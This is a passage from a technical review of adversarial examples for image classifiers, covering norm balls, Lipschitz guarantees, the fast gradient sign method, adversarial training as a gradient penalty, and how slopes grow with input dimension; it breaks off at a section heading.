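# Adversarial perturbations, the smoothness of classifiers, and generalization

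## What norm balls, slopes and smoothness mean for a classifier

An adversarial example is an input with a small, deliberate change that makes a classifier mislabel it, although the classifier labelled the original correctly. The problem first came up with spam filters, which spammers evaded by altering their mail. In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues showed that changes to pixels that a person could hardly see also made deep neural networks mislabel images they had labelled correctly.

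One common explanation for adversarial perturbations is that the network's learned function is too steep near the original input, so a small step in the right direction changes the output a lot. On this view, a smoother function would be robust, meaning that small changes to the input would not change its labels. A function that varies less sharply between its training points also seems more likely to be right about new inputs, so smoothing might raise ordinary accuracy as well. Testing this argument requires exact definitions of "small", "steep" and "smooth".

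### Logits, loss and margin

A classifier takes an input x, a list of d numbers such as the brightness of each pixel, and returns one raw score, called a logit, for each class. The class with the largest logit is the label. The usual last step is the softmax function, which Carlini and Wagner (2016) describe in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. Softmax turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to one, so we can read them as probabilities. It keeps the order of the scores, so it doesn't change the label.

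The loss is a single number that measures how badly the network's output fits the correct label, and training adjusts the network's weights to lower it. The usual loss is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, write it as log(1 + Σ exp(f_k − f_y)), where f_y is the logit of the correct class and the sum runs over all other classes k. This depends only on differences between logits, so lowering the loss means raising the correct logit relative to the rest. The margin m is the correct class's logit minus the highest other logit. The predicted label is correct while m is positive, and it changes where m crosses zero.

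Clean accuracy is accuracy on unmodified test inputs. The generalization gap is training accuracy minus test accuracy. A classifier can have a small gap and still be inaccurate. For example, if ten classes are equally common, a classifier that gives every input the same label scores about 10 per cent in both training and testing, so its gap is about zero.

### Norms and norm balls

A norm measures the size of a change δ to the input. The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes to all coordinates, the L2 norm is Euclidean length, and the L∞ norm is the largest absolute change to any single coordinate. All three are Lp norms, which *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) defines for every p ≥ 1 as the p-th root of the sum of the absolute changes, each raised to the power p, with the maximum as the case p = ∞. Researchers also use L0, the number of changed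 coordinates, which is not a true norm because doubling δ does not double the count.

The norm ball of radius ε around x is the set of all inputs within distance ε of x. Which inputs it contains depends heavily on the norm. An L∞ ball allows every pixel to change by up to ε at once, while an L0 ball allows a few pixels to change by any amount. Carlini and Wagner treat these distances as rough approximations of how similar two images look to people, and say that none is perfect.

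Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly throughout the ball. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?*, split this into two conditions: the label at x must be right, and it must stay the same everywhere in the ball. The constant classifier meets the second condition at every input but has a robust accuracy of only 10 per cent. Checking every point of a ball is rarely possible, so researchers usually run an attack, which searches the ball for a wrongly labelled point. Because an attack can miss such a point, the robust accuracy it measures is an upper bound on the true figure. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) note in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that the smallest adversarial change an attack finds is likewise an upper bound on the smallest that exists.

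### The input gradient and the dual norm

The input gradient is the derivative of the loss, or of one output, with respect to each coordinate of the input. Training instead uses the derivative with respect to the weights, with the inputs held fixed. The input derivatives of all the outputs form a matrix called the Jacobian.

A first-order Taylor approximation uses the gradient to estimate the function nearby:

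f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + ∇f(x)·δ

The right-hand side is the tangent of the learned function at x, the linear function with the same value and input gradient there. Many networks consist of ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the input space into pieces and is exactly linear, up to a constant, on each piece. Petersen and Zech (2025) use this in *Mathematical theory of deep learning* to construct adversarial examples. If the piece around x is large enough, the tangent gives the exact place where the label changes.

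Within a ball of radius ε, the tangent can rise or fall by at most ε times the dual norm of the gradient. The dual norm is the largest change that a linear function with that gradient can undergo within a unit ball. For the L∞ ball, the worst perturbation moves every coordinate by ε in the direction of its slope's sign, which is the step the fast gradient sign method takes, and the changes add up to ε times the gradient's L1 norm. For the L1 ball, the worst perturbation moves only the steepest coordinate, so the dual norm is L∞. For the L2 ball, the worst perturbation points along the gradient, and the dual norm is also L2.

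Suppose a linear classifier has two input features and two classes. Let f(x) = w·x + b be the logit of one class minus the logit of the other, with w = (3, −4), and let x be an input where f(x) = 2. The label changes where f reaches zero, so an adversarial perturbation has to lower f by 2.

| Norm of the ball | Dual norm | Dual norm of w | Nearest label change | Its distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
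| L2 | L2 | 5 | (−0.24, +0.32) | 2/5 = 0.4 |
| L∞ | L1 | 7 | (−0.29, +0.29) | 2/7 ≈ 0.29 |
| L1 | L∞ | 4 | (0, +0.5) | 2/4 = 0.5 |

A classifier with w = (5, 0) and the same value of 2 at x has its nearest label change at distance 0.4 in all three norms. Compared with the classifier with w = (3, −4), it is equally robust in L2, more robust in L∞, and less robust in L1. Robustness can therefore only be measured once a norm is chosen. For linear classifiers with more than two classes, Hein and Andriushchenko use the same kind of quotient. They divide the logit difference by the dual norm of the difference between two weight vectors, and take the smallest value over all wrong classes.

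### Slopes over a whole ball

The gradient at x describes the function only at that point, but an attacker may move anywhere in the norm ball around x. The local Lipschitz constant is the largest ratio of output change to input change within that ball, and the global constant is the largest such ratio over all inputs. Weng and colleagues recall that for a differentiable function on a ball, the local constant equals the largest dual norm of the gradient in the ball, so it bounds how steep the function can be there.

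Input curvature is how fast the gradient changes with the input, measured by the second derivatives with respect to the input. Where curvature is high, the tangent at x approximates the function poorly over the rest of the ball. Suppose that along some line through x the difference between two logits is 2 − 50t², with t the distance from x. The slope at x is zero, so the tangent predicts no label change at any distance, but the label changes at t = 0.2, where the slope is −20. This is why Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, reject the size of the gradient at a data point as a test of robustness, because it can give "a false sense of security". In a ReLU network, the second derivatives are zero inside each linear piece and the gradient jumps at the borders, so curvature has to mean the change in gradient over a finite step.

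### A guarantee from margin and slope

The Lipschitz constant yields a simple proof of robustness. Let g be the correct class's logit minus the logit of some other class, let g(x) = m, and let L be the Lipschitz constant of g in a ball of radius R around x. By the definition of L, a perturbation δ inside the ball lowers g by at most L‖δ‖, so

g(x + δ) ≥ m − L‖δ‖.

The right-hand side stays positive as long as ‖δ‖ is smaller than m/L, so no perturbation that small swaps the two classes. The perturbation must also stay within R, because L applies only inside the ball. With several wrong classes, we compute m/L for each and keep the smallest.

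A larger ball permits larger perturbations but usually contains steeper slopes, so Hein and Andriushchenko choose the radius R that gives the largest guarantee. For the curve 2 − 50t², the slope within R is at most 100R. The guarantee is the smaller of 2/(100R) and R, and its maximum is about 0.14, which is below the true distance of 0.2.

If the Lipschitz constant L is known only for the whole vector of logits, the bound has to allow for one logit rising while the other falls. Tsuzuku and colleagues prove that the safe radius in L2 then shrinks to m/(√2·L). Luo and colleagues extend the result to the other Lp norms, replacing √2 with 2^(1−1/p).

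The nearest adversarial example may be far away even when m/L is small, because the steepest slope in the ball may lie off to one side or point towards a higher margin. *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (2023) gives two reasons why such certificates can be very loose: the constant describes the worst case, and a tight bound on it is hard to compute. The quick method multiplies bounds for the separate layers. Tsuzuku and colleagues estimated how much looseness arises at each step for a network without special training. Their product bound was about 40 times the largest global slope they could find, the global slope was only 1.13 times the local one, and the smallest adversarial perturbation they found was 1.82 times the radius that the local slope gave. Their slope estimates came from a search for large gradients, which can only come out too low, so the factor of 40 probably overstates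 the looseness of the product bound, but it is still much larger than the other two factors.

Local constants also have an advantage in principle. Hein and Andriushchenko argue that an ideal robust classifier is nearly flat over large regions and changes sharply between them. Its global constant depends on those sharp transitions, which may be far from any data, so the constant gives a poor guarantee even though the classifier is very robust.

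### Why slopes mean little without margins

Multiplying every logit by ten preserves the order of the scores at every input, so the predicted labels, clean accuracy and robust accuracy don't change. L and the margin m both grow tenfold, which leaves m/L unchanged. A network with logit slopes ten times those of another may therefore be just as robust, and a training method that rewards small slopes can achieve them by shrinking all the logits, without improving robustness.

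The slope of the loss changes differently again. In the example with w = (3, −4), if the current label is correct, the loss is log(1 + exp(−f)) and its input gradient is −1/(1 + exp(f)) times the gradient of f. At f = 2, the L2 length of the loss gradient is about 0.6. After the multiplication by ten, f is 20 and the length is about 0.0000001. The logits are now ten times steeper and the loss is millions of times flatter, but the nearest label change is still 0.4 away. Anyone claiming that one network is smoother than another therefore has to say which function's slope they are comparing, and has to measure logit slopes relative to the margin.

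### Two words with two meanings each

"Tangent" has a second use in this literature. Natural inputs fill very little of the space of possible inputs, because almost every random arrangement of pixels is noise. Researchers often assume that natural inputs lie near a lower-dimensional surface, called the data manifold. Its tangent directions are the small changes that stay on the surface, such as a slight rotation of a handwritten digit. These directions depend only on the data, whereas the tangent of the learned function depends on the network.

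In an example adapted from Petersen and Zech, the nearest change in predicted label is much closer off the data manifold than along it. All data lie on the horizontal axis of a plane, and the true label everywhere in the plane is the sign of the first coordinate. A linear classifier with weights w = (0.1, 0.9) and no constant term labels every data point correctly. At the point (1, 0) its value is 0.1, and the nearest change in predicted label is 0.11 away in L2, almost straight down. Along the axis, which is the manifold's only tangent direction, the predicted label does not change until the origin, at distance 1. The distances differ this much because the classifier's function is nine times steeper perpendicular to the axis than along it.

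"Generalize" usually means that a classifier does well on new data. Hein and Andriushchenko also write that adversarial manipulations "generalize across neural networks", meaning that an example made to fool one network often fools others. Carlini and Wagner call this transferability, which is a better name because it avoids confusion with accuracy on new data.

### Three claims

The argument that smoothness brings both robustness and accuracy combines three claims, and each can fail while the others hold.

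1. Adversarial examples exploit steep local slopes.
2. Reducing the slopes makes a classifier robust.
3. Functions with small slopes classify new data better.

Tsuzuku and colleagues assume that adversarial perturbations indicate a steep loss around the data. A version of this for logits follows from the contrapositive of the guarantee. If an adversarial example lies at distance d from an input x with margin m, some logit difference has fallen by at least m over that distance, so its Lipschitz constant is at least m/d. But if the margin is small, m/d can be small too, and the function need not be very steep. The proof also doesn't show whether the function is already steep at x, where the tangent would reveal it, or only further along the path to the adversarial example.

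Reducing a classifier's slopes makes it robust only if its margins stay large enough. Tsuzuku and colleagues point out that if their training method demands an extremely large safe radius, the best solution is a constant function, which is smooth and stable but useless as a classifier. A better solution exists for any finite training set with two labels, though training may not find it. Petersen and Zech prove that some ReLU network classifies every training point correctly and has no adversarial example within a certain distance of any of them, namely half the distance between the closest two points with opposite labels. *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* (2018) attributed the weak guarantees of the time to underfitting, because they were about as weak on training data as on validation data, and larger networks and longer training hardly improved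 them.

That existence proof covers only training points, so accuracy on new data needs separate evidence. The classifier with w = (0.1, 0.9) has perfect clean accuracy and an adversarial example close to every data point, while the constant classifier has no slope and is wrong nine times in ten. Researchers dispute what happens between these extremes. According to Wu and colleagues, early work found that training on adversarial examples reduced overfitting, but later work found that training against strong attacks lowered clean accuracy.

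An attack, including the strong one that Carlini and Wagner designed, searches over inputs while holding the network's weights fixed. It can therefore test whether the function the network computes has steep slopes near the data. To find out how smaller slopes affect robustness or accuracy, researchers have to change that function, and an attack helps with this only when its output is used in training.

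## The calculation that turns a worst-case perturbation into a penalty on slope

Training on the perturbed inputs that an attack finds changes the function near the training points. When the perturbations are small, training on the worst one in a norm ball amounts to adding a penalty on the input gradient. A short calculation shows this, starting from the simplest attack on a neural network.

### The fast gradient sign method

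A digital image often stores eight bits per pixel, so it discards any difference smaller than 1/255 of the brightness range. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argue that a classifier therefore should not change its label when every pixel moves by less than that. These changes form a small L∞ ball, and the attacker looks for the one that raises the loss J the most.

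Finding the exact maximum is hard for a deep network, so they replace the loss with its tangent. With g for the input gradient of the loss and n for the number of input coordinates,

J(x + δ) ≈ J(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ.

In the L∞ ball each δᵢ can take any value from −ε to ε, whatever the others are, so the sum is largest when every term is largest. This happens at δᵢ = ε where the slope gᵢ is positive and at δᵢ = −ε where it is negative. In one formula,

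δ = ε·sign(g),

and the tangent rises by ε‖g‖₁. This is the fast gradient sign method. One pass of backpropagation, the procedure that training already uses to compute derivatives, gives g, so the attack is much cheaper than the iterative optimization that Szegedy and colleagues had used in 2013.

In an L2 ball, the worst perturbation points along the gradient, because the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the tangent's rise to ‖g‖₂‖δ‖₂ and only that direction reaches the limit. The L2 attack is therefore δ = εg/‖g‖₂, and the tangent rises by ε‖g‖₂. Helland and VanHoudnos (2021) give the general rule in *On the Human-Recognizability Phenomenon of Adversarially Trained Deep Image Classifiers*. For an Lp ball, the worst perturbation has δᵢ proportional to sign(gᵢ)|gᵢ|^(q−1), where 1/p + 1/q = 1, and the tangent rises by ε times the Lq norm of g. The sign step is the case q = 1, and the gradient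 step is the case q = 2.

The sign step moves a pixel by the full ε even if its slope is almost zero. Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018), in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, tested how much moving these pixels adds to the error of a linear classifier that separates handwritten 3s from 7s. They multiplied the normalized gradient by 100 and clipped each coordinate to ±ε, which leaves the pixels with the smallest slopes nearly unchanged. The resulting perturbation had a smaller L2 norm than the sign step but gave almost the same error rate, 58.9 per cent compared with 59.1 per cent. Part of the noisy look of sign-step perturbations therefore comes from pixels that hardly affect the score.

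### Many small slopes add up

For a linear score w·x, the sign perturbation changes the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. If there are n weights with mean absolute value m, the change is εmn. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has n = 3,072 inputs. With m = 0.01 and ε = 8/255, each input contributes about 0.0003 on average, but together they change the score by about 0.96.

Random changes of the same size affect the score far less, because most of the contributions cancel. If all weights have magnitude m and each input moves up or down by ε at random, the score typically changes by εm√n, or about 0.017. The worst perturbation changes it √n ≈ 55 times as much, so a classifier can withstand a lot of random noise and still have an adversarial example nearby.

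Goodfellow and colleagues used this argument against earlier suggestions that adversarial examples come from the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks. A linear function has no curvature, yet a barely visible perturbation can change this one's output by 0.96. To protect a classifier, smoothness therefore has to mean small slopes, measured in the dual of the norm that bounds the perturbation, and not just an absence of curvature.

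The argument leaves out the margin, which determines whether a change of 0.96 is enough to flip the classification. Suppose someone enlarges every image by copying each pixel into a block of four. A linear classifier can compute the same score as before by giving each copy a quarter of the original pixel's weight. The L1 norm of its weights and the margin of every image stay the same, so the classifier is exactly as robust in L∞ as the original, although n has quadrupled. Increasing n makes a classifier more vulnerable only if the weights do not shrink enough to compensate.

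### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that minimize the average loss on the training data. Adversarial training replaces the loss at each point with the largest loss in the norm ball around it:

minimize over θ the average of max L(x + δ, y), with the maximum over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

The inner maximization attacks the current network, and the outer minimization trains the network as usual on the perturbed inputs. *Jacobian Adversarially Regularized Networks for Robustness* (Chan, Tay and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual approximation to the inner problem, projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD takes several small gradient steps that raise the loss, and after each step it moves the point back into the ball if it has left. Because an attack can miss the true maximum, training may underestimate the network's worst-case loss.

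Goodfellow and colleagues used a milder objective, half the clean loss plus half the loss after a fast gradient sign step. They recomputed the perturbations throughout training to match the current weights. Each update treats the perturbation as fixed. The derivative of the sign function is zero everywhere except at zero, where it is undefined, so gradient descent cannot account for how the perturbation will change with the weights.

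The gradient penalty follows by substitution. The largest rise of the tangent in the ball is ε times the dual norm of the gradient, which the formula below writes as ‖·‖\*, so for small ε

max L(x + δ, y) ≈ L(x, y) + ε‖∇ₓL(x, y)‖\*.

With the half-and-half objective, the penalty has weight ε/2. *Invariant Backpropagation* (Demyanov, Bailey and colleagues, 2015) gives this expansion for the fast gradient sign method, and *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) gives it for any norm.

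The norm used to bound the perturbation determines which slopes are penalized most. Suppose the loss has slope 1 in a single pixel and 0 elsewhere at one training point, and slope 0.1 in each of 100 pixels at another. Both gradients have an L2 norm of 1, so training in an L2 ball penalizes them equally. Training in an L∞ ball penalizes the L1 norm, which is 1 for the first gradient and 10 for the second, so it mostly flattens the gradient spread over many pixels. Training in an L1 ball penalizes the L∞ norm, which is 1 for the first and 0.1 for the second, so it mostly flattens the slope in the single steep pixel.

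Simon-Gabriel and colleagues checked the equivalence on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They trained convolutional networks of the same design, some with a gradient penalty, some on one-step attacks and some on seven-step PGD attacks. To convert ε from L∞ to L2, they multiplied it by √n, because an L2 ball needs a radius √n times larger to allow the same change in every pixel. For n = 3,072, an L∞ radius of 8/255 corresponds to an L2 radius of about 1.74. After this conversion, a penalty and an attack of the same strength led to nearly the same gradient norms, vulnerability and accuracy. The average size of the loss gradient almost determined how vulnerable a network was, whichever training method was used. The attacks in this test moved each pixel by at most 0.5 per cent of its range, about a sixth of 8/255, so the agreement supports the approximation for very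 small perturbations.

The L1 and L2 penalties were unexpectedly almost interchangeable. The two norms of the gradient were nearly proportional across all the networks tested, as expected if every gradient spreads over many pixels with slopes of similar size. Gradients concentrated in a single pixel, for which the choice of norm matters most, evidently had little effect on the results.

### The logistic case, where the attack is exact

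In logistic regression, a linear classifier with two classes, the worst perturbation has an exact formula. Let the label y be 1 or −1, and let f(x) = w·x + b be the logit difference, so that the margin is y(w·x + b). The loss is ζ(−y(w·x + b)), where ζ(z) = log(1 + exp(z)). Since this loss rises as the margin falls, the worst perturbation is the one that lowers the margin the most. In the L∞ ball that is −εy·sign(w), which lowers it by ε‖w‖₁. The adversarial loss is therefore

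ζ(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w·x + b)).

Goodfellow and colleagues print this formula with y outside the bracket, as ζ(y(ε‖w‖₁ − w·x − b)), which is right only for y = 1. For y = −1, the sign of ε‖w‖₁ is wrong, so the supposed attack would raise the margin and lower the loss.

When w is again (3, −4), its L1 norm is 7. With ε = 0.1, the attack lowers a margin of 2 by 0.1 × 7 = 0.7, to 1.3.

| Case | Loss |
|---|---|
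| Clean input | 0.127 |
| Average over random steps of ±0.1 in each coordinate | 0.140 |
| Worst case as estimated from the tangent | 0.210 |
| True worst case | 0.241 |

The tangent's estimate comes from the loss gradient, whose L1 norm is 7/(1 + e²) ≈ 0.83, so the penalty adds 0.083 to the clean loss. The remaining 0.031 comes from curvature, because the loss gets steeper as the margin shrinks. The attack is still exact because the logit is linear, which makes the worst direction the same everywhere. The tangent's only error is in the size of the increase in loss. With ε = 0.01, the tangent's estimate is too low by just 0.0003. A tenfold smaller step makes the error more than a hundred times smaller, roughly as expected if the error grows with ε².

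The formula resembles logistic regression with L1 weight decay, except that weight decay adds λ‖w‖₁ outside ζ rather than inside it. If ‖w‖₁ grows by a small amount while the margin stays fixed, weight decay adds λ times that amount to the loss, whatever the margin. In the example above, the adversarial loss grows by 0.021 times that amount at a margin of 2, but by only about 0.00001 times at a margin of 10, so the penalty nearly disappears once an example is classified correctly by a large margin. If the model cannot fit the data well enough to reach large margins, the penalty doesn't fade, and Goodfellow and colleagues warn that adversarial training will then make the underfitting worse.

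Weight decay overstates the danger even more when there are more than two classes, because a single perturbation can rarely align with the weights of every class at once. Goodfellow and colleagues encountered this problem in a maxout network, whose units each output the largest of several linear functions. Adversarial training worked well with ε = 0.25, but L1 decay on the first layer with a coefficient of only 0.0025 kept training error above 5 per cent, and smaller coefficients brought no benefit.

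Galloway, Tanay and Taylor think that researchers dismissed weight decay too early. They say that adversarial training shifts the data relative to the loss, by ε‖w‖₁ in the formula above, while weight decay changes the scale of the margins in the loss. On the task of telling 3s from 7s, the logistic regression of Goodfellow and colleagues misclassified 99 per cent of attacked images at ε = 0.25. Strong L1 decay reduced this to 43 per cent, although the error on clean images rose from 1.6 to about 4 per cent. So the failure of weight decay in the maxout network does not carry over to linear classifiers. Galloway and colleagues add that the error rate at a single ε is a poor measure of general robustness, and that researchers should report how accuracy falls as ε grows.

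### Older penalties on slope

Researchers penalized input slopes to improve accuracy on new data long before anyone used such penalties against adversarial examples. The supposed link between smoothness and generalization began with that earlier work.

In the early 1990s, Harris Drucker and Yann LeCun proposed double backpropagation. Etmann (2019), in *A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation*, gives its objective as

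L(x, y) + λ‖∇ₓL(x, y)‖₂².

Penalizing the slope requires computing the input gradient and then differentiating its size with respect to the weights, which takes a second round of backpropagation. Drucker and LeCun reasoned that a classifier slightly less sensitive to changes in its input should generalize better. Much later, according to Chan and colleagues, other researchers found that the same penalty also makes networks more robust to adversarial examples.

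Double backpropagation penalizes the squared gradient norm, λ‖∇ₓL‖₂², while adversarial training in an L2 ball adds a penalty of ε‖∇ₓL‖₂, to first order. The squared penalty is approximately the rise in loss after a step of λ∇ₓL, which is longer where the loss is steeper, whereas an attack takes a step of length ε at every point. The penalty in double backpropagation therefore falls mostly on the steepest training points and hardly at all on the flat ones.

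Both penalties act on the slope of the loss, which is small wherever the network is confidently right. *L1-norm double backpropagation adversarial defense* (Seck, Loosli and Canu, 2019) avoids this by penalizing the L1 norm of each output's gradient separately. *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization* (Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida, 2019) also leaves the loss out of the penalty and uses (λ/2)‖J‖²_F, where J is the Jacobian of the logits and ‖J‖²_F is the sum of its squared entries. For a linear model, the Jacobian is the weight matrix, so this penalty is L2 weight decay.

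Patrice Simard and colleagues designed Tangent Prop for changes that are known to preserve the label, such as a slight rotation or shift of a digit. The user chooses a transformation with a strength θ, where θ = 0 leaves the image alone. The derivative of the image with respect to θ at zero is a tangent vector t, in the sense of a direction along the data manifold. In the form Demyanov and colleagues give, with squares, the objective is

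L(x, y) + (β/2)‖J·t‖₂²,

where J is the Jacobian of the network's predictions. The penalty applies only to the slope along t. For the linear classifier with w = (3, −4) and a transformation along t = (0.8, 0.6), the slope is 3 × 0.8 − 4 × 0.6 = 0, so Tangent Prop adds nothing to the loss, although the nearest change of label is still only 0.4 away in L2 at a margin of 2. Tangent Prop uses knowledge about the task that a norm ball does not contain, but it offers no protection in directions that nobody has listed. It also gets slower with each transformation. According to Demyanov and colleagues, training with two shifts, two scalings and a rotation took six times as long as ordinary training.

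A third method adds random noise to the training inputs, so that the network cannot fit the exact positions of the training points. In 1995 Christopher Bishop showed that this is equivalent to Tikhonov regularization, which adds a penalty on the squared size of a function's derivatives. The linear case shows why. Suppose the loss is the squared error (f(x) − t)², where t is now the target value, and the noise in each coordinate is independent with mean zero and variance σ². The first-order effects of the noise cancel on average, because upward and downward changes are equally likely, but their squares do not. The average loss is

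(f(x) − t)² + σ²‖∇ₓf‖₂².

If f is curved, small noise adds another term, σ²(f(x) − t) times the sum of the second derivatives of f. This term averages to zero where f(x) equals the average target for inputs at x, leaving only the penalty on slope.

The noise penalty grows with the square of the noise size, while the adversarial penalty grows in proportion to ε, so for small changes adversarial training smooths much more strongly. In the logistic example, random steps raised the loss by 0.013 and the worst step by 0.114. With two coordinates, one random step in four is the worst one, but with 3,072 coordinates a random step almost never is. As a control, Goodfellow and colleagues trained maxout networks with random noise of the same size as their attack, and the networks still misclassified about nine in ten attacked digits, much like a network trained without noise.

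### Slopes grow with the number of inputs

Goodfellow and colleagues' estimate εmn grows in proportion to n if the mean weight m stays fixed. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues point out that m doesn't stay fixed in a real network. Training starts from random weights, and the usual schemes make these smaller for units with more inputs, so that signals stay the same size from layer to layer. He initialization sets the variance of a weight to 2 divided by the unit's number of inputs, so a typical first-layer weight shrinks as 1/√n and εmn grows only as √n. If the images grow from 32 by 32 to 64 by 64 pixels, the change of 0.96 becomes about 1.93, rather than the 3.86 that a fixed m would give. Weights that shrank as 1/n, like those of the classifier for copied pixels, would remove the growth, but when a deep network starts with much smaller weights, the signal fades from layer to layer and training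 fails.

The same growth has been proved for ReLU networks of any depth with fully connected or convolutional layers at initialization. Every path from an input to a logit contributes to the slope, and He initialization exactly compensates for the number of paths, so the result doesn't depend on the architecture. The slope with respect to each input shrinks as 1/√n, so the L2 norm of the gradient doesn't depend on n and its L1 norm grows as √n. The proof assumes that ReLU units block half of their inputs independently of the weights, which is only approximately true, and it doesn't cover residual networks, in which some connections skip layers.

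Training changes the weights, so the theorem no longer applies. To test whether the growth persists, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged the CIFAR-10 images to 64, 128 and 256 pixels per side by copying pixels, and trained networks of similar structure and equal size on each version. Copying adds no information and does not make the classes harder to separate, so any extra vulnerability must come from the classifier. Accuracy on clean images was the same at every resolution, but the L1 norm of the loss gradient still grew as √n. PGD training weakened the growth and, when strong enough, removed it, but by then accuracy had begun to fall.

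Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues (2019), in *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability*, dispute that ordinary training has to preserve the growth of vulnerability with input dimension. They blame batch normalization, which shifts and rescales each unit's input to have mean zero and variance one over a small batch of examples. When they replaced it with L2 weight decay, the relationship disappeared. At a fixed image size, on photographs of house numbers, batch normalization raised clean accuracy from 92.6 to 94.5 per cent but lowered accuracy under a PGD attack in L∞ from 27 to 10 per cent.

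The two groups disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also found that strong regularization removes the growth, and their theorem is about networks before training, so the 2019 result does not contradict it. It is not yet known why ordinary training leaves the growth in place. The replacement experiment removes batch normalization and adds weight decay at the same time, so it shows that the growth is avoidable, but not how much of it batch normalization causes.

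A gradient at one input can also understate how steep a network is elsewhere. Dirksen, Finke and colleagues (2025) calculated the global Lipschitz constant for random ReLU networks with a single output in *Optimal estimates for the ℓ^p-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks*. The table compares their results for wide networks without bias terms with Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' results for the gradient at a typical input. It shows only how each quantity grows with n.

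| Norm of the ball | Dual norm | Gradient at a typical input (Simon-Gabriel and colleagues) | Global Lipschitz constant (Dirksen and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | L1 | √n | n |
| L2 | L2 | constant | √n |
| L1 | L∞ | 1/√n | √n |

Most of the difference between the columns comes from the initialization. Dirksen and colleagues scale the first-layer weights by the width of the network instead of the number of inputs, so the individual slopes do not shrink as n grows, and every entry gains a factor of √n. This accounts for the whole difference in L∞ and L2, where a typical gradient is about as steep as the steepest one, up to a factor that depends only weakly on depth.

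For the L1 ball, the extra factor would turn 1/√n into a constant, but the global constant grows as √n. The gradient at a fixed input behaves like n independent Gaussian numbers. For n = 3,072, the largest of these is about 4, while √n is about 55. So somewhere in the input space, the function is far steeper along a single coordinate than it is at a typical input. That place may be far from any natural image. The weights are also random, so the result describes the function only at the start of training.

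### Small perturbations and training points

The equivalence between adversarial training and a gradient penalty holds only for small ε, and how small depends on the network as well as the pixels. For the classifier with w = (3, −4), an attack at ε = 0.1 lowers the margin of one input from 0.5 to −0.2, so the input has an adversarial example. The true worst loss is 0.80, and the clean loss plus the gradient penalty is 0.74. Multiplying w and b by ten leaves robustness unchanged, as does any rescaling of the logits, but the margin becomes 5 and the attack lowers it by 7. The true worst loss rises to 2.13, while the clean loss plus the gradient penalty falls to 0.05. A network can therefore reduce the penalized loss by enlarging its logits without becoming more robust, whereas in adversarial training the larger logits would raise the loss on this input.

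Demyanov and colleagues describe the same difference in terms of derivatives. A gradient penalty affects only the first derivative at the training point, while adversarial training with a finite step also affects higher derivatives, including curvature. Seck and colleagues try to control more of the ball by penalizing the slope at the adversarial example as well as at the original input. Even this extra penalty does not guarantee that the label stays the same, because a function can be flat at both ends of a segment and still have a step in the middle.

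The calculation also concerns only inputs that the network trains on. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found in experiments on enlarged images that smoothness near these inputs did not carry over to new ones. As training went on, the loss gradient shrank on the training data but grew on the test data, and the gap was wider for larger images.

The derivation also gives no reason to expect better test accuracy, because it never uses the fact that the labels are correct. If the labels were assigned by coin toss, adversarial training would still penalize the dual norm of the gradient with the same weight ε, even though no classifier could predict new labels better than chance. Drucker and LeCun expected a less sensitive classifier to generalize better, but that was a separate hypothesis about real data.

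## What attacks on trained networks reveal about their local shape

Attacks provide evidence about how steep trained networks are near real images and how far from an image the tangent stays accurate, because every successful attack identifies a direction and a distance at which the label changes. We can't learn either from the tangent calculation, which applies to any differentiable classifier.

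### The first search and the idea of pockets

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest L2 change r that gives an image x a chosen wrong label l while every pixel stays in its valid range. Labels change abruptly, which makes this condition hard to optimize directly, so they minimized

c‖r‖ + loss(x + r, l)

instead. The loss here refers to the wrong label, so lowering it pushes the network towards l, and c sets the price of distance. They solved the problem with L-BFGS, a standard method that estimates curvature from successive gradients, and repeated it with different values of c to find a close image with the label l.

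The search found an adversarial example for every image tested, on every network. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, average changes of about 0.06 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, reduced the accuracy of small networks to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits almost unreadable but left accuracy at 51 per cent.

Kernel methods, which classify an input by its similarity to training points, assume that inputs close enough to a training point should get its label. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that this smoothness assumption fails for deep networks. They suggested that adversarial examples lie in "pockets" that random sampling almost never hits, even though there is one near almost every image. They compared these pockets to the rational numbers, which have zero probability among the reals but lie arbitrarily close to every real number.

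Some of their own results are hard to reconcile with the idea of pockets. Three of their MNIST classifiers were linear, so the boundary between any two classes was flat. The one with the least weight decay still lost all its accuracy at an average change of 0.062, about the same change as for the networks with hidden layers. The strongest weight decay raised the average change needed to 0.14, but it also raised test error from 7.4 to 20 per cent.

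They also calculated how much each layer of AlexNet, a large image classifier, could stretch a change in its input. The eight bounds range from 2.75 to 11, and their product is about 800,000. *On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks* (Zou, Balan and Singh, 2018) uses the ratio of squared output change to squared input change to compare a tighter bound with measurements for AlexNet and GoogLeNet. The bound was about a thousand times the largest local ratio found numerically, which was around 1. Between ImageNet photographs, the ratio was only about 0.001. Bounds computed from the weights therefore exaggerate how steep these networks are, while comparisons between ordinary images miss the steepest directions.

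### Evidence for the linear explanation

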